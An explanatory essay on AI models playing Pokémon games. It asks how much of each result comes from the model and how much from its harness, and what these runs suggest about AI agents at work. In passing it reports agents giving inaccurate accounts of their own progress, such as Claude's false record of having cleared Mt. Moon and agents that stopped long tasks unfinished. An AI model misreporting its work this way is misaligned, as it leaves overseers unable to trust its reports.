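The second run took about a third as many steps as the first but half as many hours, because each step took longer. It might have been shorter still if Gemini had skipped the Seafoam Islands, as it had in the first run. In this optional five-floor dungeon, the player must push boulders through holes to block currents in the water below. Google considers it probably the hardest dungeon in the game.

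Gemini also needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, partly because its team was less overpowered than in the first run. After some of its defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, with the harness's help on the boulder puzzles, although it could have used FLY to return straight to the Elite Four.

### An independent experimenter's trials

The experimenter who compared Claude, Gemini and o3 added one aid after another, mostly while Claude was playing, to make up for the models' poor vision and memory without making decisions for them.

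| Addition | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| Coordinates written on the screenshot | Helped Claude tell which tile was which, but it still used the navigation tool only now and then |
| Labels the model could attach to places | Helped Claude find its way back to the Pokémon Center; the overall benefit was small |
| Colored squares on visited tiles | Did little to draw the model to new places |
| Advice to use the squares for a depth-first search | Led to a credible search of Viridian Forest, which Claude abandoned just before the exit |
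| Red and cyan squares for blocked and open tiles | Reduced attempts to walk through obstacles but didn't end them |
| A text map drawn by the model | Probably did more harm than good, because the coordinates were inconsistent |

The label tool was useful but had a small effect because Claude didn't use it reliably. Claude labeled places only when given firm instructions, including an order to label every door or staircase it had just gone through. Without them, it didn't recognize that a door was worth remembering. Occasionally it labeled a random piece of ground as an entrance, and because the tool kept the false label, the mistake could distract Claude for hundreds of actions.

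The squares marking visited tiles were accurate, but Claude could ignore them and usually kept to its own plan until it also received advice on how to search.

*Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, the release of the experimenter's code, describes later improvements to the harness, including replacing the colored squares with words printed on the tiles, such as "Impassable", "Explored" and "Check Here". Models seemed to do better when the information was exactly where they needed it and they didn't have to look up a legend.

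The code now also drew the map, which the models had done badly, and labeled each tile with its distance in moves from the character. This makes finding a route much easier because the program has already done the search. If a door is seven moves away, the model can look for a neighboring tile marked six, then one marked five, and so on back to the character.

A later version listed each tile's coordinates instead of drawing a grid. This worked better, probably because a model reads text in sequence, so two tiles that touch vertically in a drawing are a whole line apart in the text. With coordinates, the model can compare two numbers.

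All these changes helped somewhat, but none made the models good at the game. The experimenter judged the changes by watching, without repeated runs, so the small differences between their effects are uncertain. The search advice is the most interesting change because it gave Claude no new information about the forest. Claude was evidently already able to use depth-first search but didn't do so there without the advice.

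### GPT-5.1 in Pokémon Crystal

In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. One viewer estimated that this was only about three times as long as a person would need. Gemini 3 Pro took roughly 424 hours.

The same viewer called GPT-5.1's harness fairly minimal, but it had several of the most useful parts. Harnesses of this kind had a map that filled in as the model explored, map markers, instructions to explore first, and a navigator that relied on the model's reasoning.

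These parts depend on one another. The instructions prompt the agent to fill in the map, which the navigator needs to plan a route. The markers record why a place matters. With these parts together, the model has less need to interpret each screen and remember where everything is. It still has to decide what to do next, fight battles and solve puzzles.

A short list of tools can therefore make a harness look weaker than it is. Claude's harness also had few tools, but it had no automatic map, so Claude had to work out a building's layout from its own notes.

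### Jev and the prepared choices

Jev's run went much further in this direction. The decision model, which gives the odds for each option on a list, finished Pokémon Red in 37 hours and 40 minutes, while GPT-5 took about seven days.

Software prepared Jev's options. It held a guide to the route through the game and computed the paths, so Jev didn't have to work out where to go or how to get there. Mathiesen writes on the project's website, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line introduces an advertisement for his company's product, an assistant that shows people the next step in an app, so he had a commercial reason to emphasize the guide. But he was also unusually frank about how much the software contributed.

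With this setup, agents would be unlikely to get stuck in most of the ways they did in earlier Pokémon runs. A correct guide would have directed Claude 3.7 Sonnet back into Mt. Moon and Opus 4.5 to the Card Key, and the pathfinding software would have taken them there.

When Jev had to choose single buttons instead, it reportedly couldn't get out of the first town. This was far harder because a walk that had been one choice now took many. The contrast suggests that Jev could choose well among sensible options but couldn't build a plan out of individual moves. Claude Fable 5, however, finished FireRed from screenshots while choosing the buttons itself.

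Even with a guide, Jev needed the coaching from Claude Opus 5 that Downing reported. A guide can list the next destination, but it can't anticipate every situation in which the prepared options fail. When they fail, someone or something has to notice the problem and find another way forward. In Jev's run a language model did this, though the stuck language models had struggled to do it for themselves.

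## Dividing the credit between model and harness

Jev finished Pokémon Red with a guide and computed routes, while Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with neither. Each completed game shows that the model and its harness were enough together, but not how much either contributed. Failures are also hard to attribute. If an agent spent weeks stuck in one building, a better model might have got out sooner, but so might the same model with a map.

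Gemini 3 Pro finished one Pokémon game in 173 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in another. In their paper on the PokéAgent Challenge, a contest and benchmark for Pokémon agents, Karten and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell which result is better, because the games, the harnesses and the standards for judging the results all differed.

### The comparison that would separate them

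To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, researchers would run several models on each of several harnesses and repeat every combination. They could then compare models on the same harness, and harnesses running the same model, to see how much difference each makes.

Dividing the credit would require testing every model with every harness, because the two effects may not simply add up. A map may help only models that get lost, and a complicated set of tools may help only models good enough to use them. If so, no fixed split, such as 60% model and 40% harness, would be correct.

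The public streams covered only a few of the combinations.

| Models | Claude stream's harness | Gemini stream's harness | OpenAI models' harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Usually one long run per model | None | None |
| Gemini | None | Several completed games | None |
| o3 and GPT | None | None | Several completed games |

Every comparison between companies on these streams is therefore also a comparison between harnesses. The anonymous experimenter came closer to a fair test by running Claude, Gemini and o3 on nearly the same harness, but those short trials covered only the early game.

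### Luck and sample size

Gemini once failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. This kind of accident has little to do with how well a model navigates or plans, but it can add hours to a run. One viewer thought a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs. These might take a year, and by then there would be new models to test.

One run of each setup is weak evidence of which is better, because two equally good setups each have a 50% chance of finishing first. With three runs each, the six finishing places can be divided between the two setups in 20 equally likely ways, so a given setup has a 1 in 20 chance of taking the first three places by luck. With five runs each, the chance of taking the first five is 1 in 252. A few runs are therefore enough to reveal a large difference, but detecting a smaller one, where the results overlap,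 takes more.

Results can vary a lot between runs of the same setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run to the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald took more than three times as long as its fastest, on the same harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run through Pokémon Blue took half as long as its first. The finished harness and the newer version of the model could plausibly explain this, but luck alone produced a larger gap for Sonnet. Some luck evens out over a full game, but less when a few obstacles account for most of the steps.

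### Changes to the harness between runs

According to Google, both of Gemini's 2025 runs through Pokémon Blue began with Squirtle. That removes one difference between the runs, but the harness and the model version both changed.

Claude's stream has the same problem, since its harness had gained some aids and lost others by the time Opus 4.7 finished Red. A run of Opus 4.6 on the newer harness would be the most useful missing comparison, because the zoom tool might have helped that model recognize the floor switches in Victory Road. Two readers of an account of Opus 4.7's win asked whether anyone had tried older models on the new harness. The reply was that Pokémon is too long and expensive for rigorous testing, and that nobody knows how the older models would do.

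The newer harness might not have helped an older model. Hershey presumably allowed longer button sequences because Opus 4.7 could handle them. An earlier model might have made more mistakes in each sequence before it next saw the screen.

### Remembered walkthroughs

Training can also give a model knowledge of part of the route. One viewer attributed much of Gemini's early lead over Claude to its recall of a single fact, that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that can be removed with CUT. Later Claude models could also recall this, along with the rough locations of some dungeon exits, but they seemed to have little or no knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles.

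This knowledge belongs to the model, since no harness supplied it. But it is different from the ability to explore an unfamiliar place, which many people would think a completed game shows.

The logs in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* show that a model playing from vision alone can still use what it learned about the game in training. Fable 5 was playing a Chinese translation of FireRed, but its notes and reasoning used the English names, including "Viridian" 304 times and "Brock" 153 times. It also correctly predicted that its rival would pick Charmander. The harness passed on only screenshots and the model's own text, so these details must have come from training.

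Switching to another official game may not solve the problem. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports a later test by the same blogger, who writes as qingze. Fable 5 remembered Hoenn, the region in Sapphire, as completely as the region in FireRed. It also played faster than it had in FireRed, even though the blogger had removed some of the advice in the harness. Emerald is also set in Hoenn, so walkthroughs influence tests on that game too.

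*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge with questions about the games. Leading models scored almost perfectly on Pokémon Red, but under 30% on how to progress through two little-documented fan-made games. The researchers then built an agent with three levels of control, its own memory and a way to revise its plans. It failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either fan-made game.

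An elaborate harness evidently doesn't guarantee progress in an unfamiliar game. But Ashok and colleagues used smaller models, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in their separate tests of short tasks, and a stronger model might get further in the full games too. Fable 5 got partway into a different fan-made game with a much thinner harness, although it was far slower there than in FireRed.

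### The PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge tried to compare models and harnesses more systematically. In its game-playing track, an agent must pass 15 milestones in Pokémon Emerald, ending with the defeat of Roxanne, the first gym leader. The agent receives screenshots and the condition of its team, but no data on items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles.

Under the heading "Harness versus Model Capability", Karten and colleagues describe each system by five features: how it represents the game, what tools it has, how its memory works, what feedback it gets, and whether the model has had further training for the task. Their own harness has a pathfinder, a route plan, and specialized sub-agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether a goal has been met.

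Five leading models ran on this harness, which fills one column of the crossed design. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed every milestone, but took much longer and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 was in between on both time and cost.

These times reflect how fast the models respond as well as how good their decisions are. Gemini 3 Flash needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro but finished sooner, because it responds faster and the game kept running while the models reasoned.

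The harness made a large difference too. Karten and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, harnesses that the model companies built mainly for programming. With the same models that had succeeded on the Pokémon harness, these agents lost track over thousands of decisions and often misjudged their progress. Without a harness, the models completed "effectively 0%" of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues conclude that models need a harness to make any progress.

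The contest suggests that the organizers' harness could be much better. Of 22 teams with valid entries, six passed all the milestones. The fastest entry that used only a language model and a harness took an hour and 29 minutes, nearly an hour less than the organizers' best average and about seven minutes more than the average human player. Each team chose its own model and harness, though, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

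In the winning entry, a language model broke the task into smaller goals and wrote scripts for them, and the team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The entry played faster than any of the language models, but its success is weak evidence about whether a language model can keep track of its own plan for hours.

### The closest thing to a crossed experiment

Two months later, Karten and colleagues' *Continual Harness* tested three sizes of Gemini 3 on several harnesses, with at least three runs of each combination. On the minimal harness, the model received screenshots, a text map of the visible area and some general instructions. It could press buttons but had no notes, saved routines or sub-agents.

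The self-improving harness started out the same, but at regular intervals it made a separate call to the same model to check the recent record for loops, failed tool calls and stalled goals. The model then rewrote the instructions, sub-agents, saved routines and notes, and the game continued from where it was.

The table gives median results for 24-hour runs on a longer list of 31 milestones in Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash's self-improving version began with material from an earlier successful run, while Pro's started from scratch. The range for Flash-Lite covers all its self-improving versions.

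| Model | Milestones, minimal harness | Cost | Milestones, self-improving harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | $215 | 100% | $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | $30 | 80% | $42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% | $11 | 3% to 13% | Similar or higher |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice between these two harnesses. On the minimal harness, Pro's milestone pass rate was 78 percentage points higher than Flash-Lite's, while switching harnesses changed each model's result by at most 17 points.

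The harness still mattered in other ways. Pro had little room to pass more milestones, but the self-improving harness cut its costs by about 40%. Flash gained little and its results varied widely, while Flash-Lite did worse. A weak model may write bad instructions for itself and then follow them, much as some agents followed their own false notes. The value of this harness therefore depended on the model, which testing only one of the three would not have shown.

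On an identical harness, the strongest model passed almost five times as many milestones as the weakest. The model therefore matters too, contrary to Karten's comment on the discussion site Hacker News that this kind of long task is "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem". The results do support the narrower claim that a good harness can make a strong model much cheaper to run.

The 98% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of effectively zero. Even the minimal harness includes a text map showing the model where it can walk, which Karten and colleagues say they included to compensate for the models' limited spatial reasoning. The map may explain some of the change, and newer models may explain much of it, but nobody has reported a test that removes only the map.

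Fujinuma and colleagues found further evidence in Pokémon Blue that the model matters. Three models won the first badge, but a fourth, Kimi K3, stalled on the same setup early in the game, around the point where Professor Oak hands out the Pokédex, and never reached Route 2.

### When the model builds its own harness

The distinction between model and harness is less clear when the model writes parts of the harness. After Blue, Zhang replaced his hand-written helpers with general tools that let Gemini run code, edit a notepad and define its own sub-agents. In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini used the notepad to record what each combination of switches did in an underground puzzle. A similar record could have helped Opus 4.5 in the Pokémon Mansion.

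Gemini deserves the credit for thinking of the table, but it needed a notepad to write it in. The self-improving harness also makes credit harder to divide, because it prompts the model at fixed intervals to look for its own failures, which a stuck agent might never have thought to do.

A Princeton thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), compares five harness setups with one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For about the first 80% of the milestones, harnesses that the model developed during play were at least as efficient as the expert-built one. Starting with a harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but performance fell in the harder parts if the model could not keep changing the harness. A strong model may therefore be able to replace much of the expert's work, provided it can keep revising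 its harness.

### Finishing with less help

The streams support the same conclusion. After viewers criticized Zhang's elaborate harness, Gemini finished Pokémon with progressively weaker ones. By about March 2026, it could finish Pokémon Blue with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's. Gemini had also improved by then, so the later run shows that a newer model could do without the automatic map and the specialist helpers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have needed them in 2025.

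Fable 5's FireRed run, announced in June 2026, went further, using what Anthropic calls a "minimal, vision-only harness". Earlier models may have needed an elaborate harness to make progress, but the strongest models now don't, at least in a game they know well.

Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the model finishes every time or only once in ten tries. The blogger's replication confirms only the start of the game. In a single run on a harness of about 800 lines of code, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40.

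Even that harness helped the model with notes, summaries and advice on how to behave. The blogger had added each rule to the instructions after something went wrong in an earlier run. "Vision-only" therefore describes only how Fable 5 got its information about the game.

### What thin and thick harnesses are good for

People who prefer a thin harness want to test the model. If a person has already found the route, labeled the trees and solved the boulder puzzles, the result partly measures that person's work. A thin harness also better shows how the model would handle a situation nobody had prepared it for. But it can understate the model's abilities. A model that reads pixelated graphics badly may fail a game whose puzzles it could solve, and the test then mostly measures how well it reads the graphics.

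The case for a thick harness is that companies give the models they use tools, instructions and often human help. One commenter on Opus 4.5's run argued that there is little reason to care what a language model can do by itself if it won't be used by itself in practice. Someone deciding whether an agent can do a job needs to know how it performs with the best available harness.

This argument needs a limit, because a harness could contain every button press needed to finish the game. Nearly any model could copy them, so the result wouldn't measure the model's judgment. The same commenter thought advice to the model should be general, but wasn't sure how general.

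One test is whether the harness's help would still work in a different game. A list of Pokémon routes would not, but a tool for saving and reusing successful routines might. Karten and colleagues later applied their self-improving harness to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and 62% of the agent's actions across 25 games came from routines it had saved. That suggests this part of the harness is useful outside Pokémon, though the percentage doesn't show how much it improved the results.

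ARC-AGI-3 also avoids the problem of memorized walkthroughs. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the games are new to the agents, and the score reflects how quickly each agent works out the rules. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in a run that cost about $20,700, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a run that cost about $25,100. Memorized walkthroughs can't explain this gap, though a different harness might have changed both scores.

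## From stuck game players to claims about AI agents

Many viewers in 2025 cared less about Pokémon than about what Claude's trouble with it implied for AI agents in general. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. A children's game needs only ordinary planning and memory.
2. The best language models failed at such a game for weeks.
3. So they lack some general ability that any useful agent needs.
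4. So capable agents are far off, or need a new method.

Julian Bradshaw, who wrote the March 2025 account of Claude's stream, came close to this view. He thought Claude lacked executive function, roughly the ability to keep track of a goal and change a plan that isn't working. He didn't rule out human-level AI within two years, but felt it would take a new paradigm. He also thought Claude would get through the game easily if it could plan slightly better. A less cautious commenter called the stream convincing evidence that language models are far from general intelligence.

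### Whether Pokémon tests ordinary planning

Pokémon requires planning and memory, but it also requires recognizing tiny images and knowing how games usually work. A commenter who helps to test games pointed out that they aren't naturally intuitive. Developers watch where human players get stuck and change the game until they no longer do. A game can therefore be easy for a child but hard for an agent for reasons that matter little in most jobs, such as difficulty recognizing a floor switch drawn in a few pixels.

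The commenters also disagreed about whom to compare Claude with. One suggested people picked at random from the world's population, many of whom have never played a video game. Another suggested someone who had read everything on the internet about the game, since Claude more or less had. Claude looks far worse in the second comparison. A third thought the fair comparison was with people who play games, just as we compare a model's code with programmers' code.

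The claim that the best models failed is also only partly true. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue less than ten weeks after Claude's stream opened, with more help from its harness. Claude, which had a minimal harness, was the model that failed for a long time.

Still, poor vision can't explain everything, because the vending agents also treated guesses as facts, and they worked without images. This is the best evidence that the weakness was general. But a weak ability can improve gradually, and the argument for a new method holds only if the ability is missing altogether.

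### How the predictions turned out

For most of 2025, no new Claude model got further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the pessimists seemed to be right. Then Opus 4.5 got further, and two models later Claude finished the game.

In May 2026, Bradshaw published an account of that win, written mostly by a friend. It attributed the win to a series of smaller advances that had finally added up, and did not call Opus 4.7 a breakthrough in intelligence. Outsiders can't see how Anthropic trained these models, so new training methods may have produced what looked like steady progress. But Opus 4.7 still relied on notes and fixed weights, like the model that got stuck in Mt. Moon.

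After the win, the stream is no longer much of a reason to hold Bradshaw's earlier view about human-level AI within two years, though the win doesn't refute that view.

The optimists were also wrong, at least about Claude. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) collected forecasts of the date, and the prediction market *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* covered the details of a single run.

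| Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A commenter: a model will finish Pokémon Red in under three months | Gemini finished Blue on 2 May 2025; Claude finished Red in May 2026 |
| March 2025 | Metaculus: Claude will most likely finish around 13 July 2025, with a 4.9% chance that it takes until after 2025 | Claude finished about ten months after that date |
| 2025 | Prediction market: 73% chance of a fourth badge in the fourth run, later 37% | No Claude model won a fourth badge before Opus 4.5 |
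| From February 2026 | Metaculus, on a new question: most likely May or June 2026 | Claude finished in May |

The first Metaculus forecast came from five people, so it reflects the views of a few interested followers, not experts. With eight forecasters, the estimate later moved past the end of 2025. A follower of the stream reported the 2026 forecast and admitted that posting hopeful updates had made the 2025 forecast worse.

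Forecasting was also easier in 2026 because Claude had reached the last cave, and the main question was when a model would get through it. In March 2025, a forecast based on Claude's pace so far could not have accounted for the Team Rocket Hideout, where the next four models got stuck.

The commenter who predicted that the game would be beaten within three months expected companies to spend far more on training models to reason. Gemini won within that time, if Pokémon Blue counts as Red, but Zhang's changes to the harness contributed a lot to the win, so the commenter's reasoning was less accurate than the prediction.

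### The same model writing software

In late 2025, while Opus 4.5 was stuck in Pokémon, programmers were using the same model for serious work. One person who read the account of its Pokémon run reported that it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day with some human feedback and review. The reader said the model depended on many text files, which it wrote and the reader lightly corrected before it continued.

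These are much better conditions than Claude had in the game. Code is text, so the model doesn't have to interpret a picture. If it forgets where something is, it can search for the name. When it makes a mistake, the programming tools often report what went wrong and on which line, whereas a failed move in Pokémon usually leaves the picture unchanged. A person also reads the notes and can correct a false one before the model builds on it.

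The same weakness can therefore delay an agent for days in one setting and seconds in another. If Opus 4.5 wrongly assumes that a piece of code needs two inputs, the program fails at once with an error message. In Silph Co., the game gave no message showing that the model's assumption about items on the ground was wrong.

Progress in software also looks smoother. On its launch page for Opus 4.7, Anthropic quotes a customer whose test of 93 coding tasks showed a 13% improvement over Opus 4.6. In Pokémon, an obstacle blocks everything after it, so a modest improvement in one ability can let a model win where its predecessor got stuck, as Opus 4.6 did in Victory Road. Someone who judged the models only by the stream would have underrated Opus 4.6 and overestimated how much Opus 4.7 improved on it.

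### Long tasks at work

Agents find software tasks harder when they aren't told which errors remain. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks in software, scientific computing, games and other fields. In a typical task, the agent has to repair a broken project. It can check its work on a few simple examples, but most of the score depends on hidden tests with harder inputs. Most runs had a limit of about 90 minutes.

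| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the best model, Grok 4.5 | 28.3% |
| Tasks solved, average of all models | 6.4% |
| Runs with partial progress | 62.8% |
| Runs with almost no progress | 30.8% |
| Unsolved runs that ended because time ran out | 79% |

The agents that ran out of time were still working, but they had earned only 10% to 35% of the full score on average, depending on the model. They weren't necessarily stuck, since some might have finished with more time. In 14 other runs, the agent earned at least 75% of the score and then stopped on its own, with time left and the work unfinished. Those runs are closer to Claude's false record of having cleared Mt. Moon.

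The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were hard for one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study didn't include any Claude models, so its results can't be compared directly with the Pokémon stream. But they show that agents have trouble finishing long tasks even when everything is text.

Researchers could test how far the failures transfer by checking whether the models that get stuck least in games also do best at long jobs. The nearest studies compare other abilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), models forecast events in simulated worlds. Their rankings on the shortest forecasts correlated at 0.63 with their rankings on real-world forecasts. The simulated rankings correlated about as strongly with a general index of AI capability, so the simulation may mostly show which models are stronger overall.

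A second *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) paper, from November, includes the strategy game FreeCiv. All nine of its scores rose with general capability across the models tested, though the rank of any single model was uncertain. But forecasting a game differs from playing it, because a forecaster never has to detect that its own plan has failed.

Tests of work agree with one another fairly well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked for shared factors behind many benchmarks, after adjusting for newer models doing better on most things. GDPval, which uses tasks from real professions, and Terminal-Bench, which uses technical tasks on a computer, depended strongly on the same factor. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) built tests from the listed tasks of each occupation. The model rankings from these tests had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's rankings for the same occupations,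 and usually predicted them at least as well as general benchmarks did. An employer would therefore learn more from a test based on the job than from a Pokémon stream.

However, most tests of AI agents at work leave out what made the Pokémon streams interesting. *MiniCorp* (2026) says that GDPval judges each piece of work in isolation, while business simulations last longer but put one agent in a small invented world. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), tests that end when the agent reaches a goal don't show whether it can recover from unexpected failures or learn from its own history. *Business Arena* (2026) says that the best models can now work coherently through very long software tasks, but that these tasks have a correct answer and nothing else changes while the agent works. A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent would get itself unstuck in a changing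 business.

Old failures can also shape opinion for too long. In April 2026, *YC-Bench* still cited the first Vending-Bench for the finding that all models fall into failure loops and rarely recover. By then, the strongest models in the second version were trading steadily throughout the simulated year.

### What a finished game leaves open

It would be just as wrong to conclude from a finished game that an agent can now cope anywhere. In March 2025, one commenter predicted that a company would finish the game and many people would change their minds. The commenter expected to object that the training data had included endless discussion of how to do it and that the harness had kept the model on track.

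Claude Fable 5's win in FireRed largely answers the objection about the harness. Fable 5 needed just over 50 hours, according to Bradshaw's running notes, *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*. An average person takes about 30 hours, and Opus 4.7 had needed 325 for Red. But the win doesn't answer the objection about training data. Bradshaw adds that there is now some reason to suspect the data included earlier runs by AI models, although too little is known to be sure.

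Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how differently people can read the same result. In January, the blog's author gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's stream provided. In August, the author counted this as achieved. The post also argues that Claude learns the game more efficiently than a child, because a child's brain does far more computation in the same time. That comparison leaves out the walkthroughs Claude had read in training.

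The author is interested in games mainly because they can show whether an agent improves over several hours of trying things out. A famous game is a poor test of this because the agent already knows so much about it. When qingze moved Fable 5 from FireRed to an unfamiliar fan-made game, the model produced 80% more text and cost 54% more for about a third of the progress. It did recover from a setback that the game made obvious. After losing to a fellow recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It had much more trouble noticing that it was lost.

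*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly with 100 new games based on popular ones. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, and 106 people each had two minutes of play per game, and the games paused while the models reasoned. The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score, and on 30% to 40% of the games the models made almost no progress. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out the rules.

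These results support viewers who thought Opus 4.5 lacked something general. But the differences between the six best models were too small to be statistically reliable, so at least one small, cheap model did about as well as Opus 4.5. The games therefore can't explain why programmers found some of these models so much more useful than others. All seven models also date from 2025, and two minutes is very little time to learn from mistakes.

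The 2025 argument continues in a stronger form based on unfamiliar games. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a paper arguing that a truly general player should master a new game in perhaps tens of hours, as a skilled person can, and that this would probably require entirely new architectures. The article argues that an AI that can't handle a new game is unlikely to cope with the real world. Using unfamiliar games avoids the problem of memorized walkthroughs, but the argument still assumes that games and work require the same abilities. Models can also already work out some of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so it is too strong to say that they can't handle new games at all.

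Other forecasts in Planned Obsolescence suggest how large the gap between games and practical work may be. The author had given an 80% chance that an AI could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of 2026. By August, every part of the job seemed possible, but the author had found no clear example of an agent doing all of it. The author had given a 20% chance for a 100-guest wedding, which was still far out of reach. The author expected poor reliability and judgment to be a serious problem in a project that size, with caterers, photographers and guests who change their plans.
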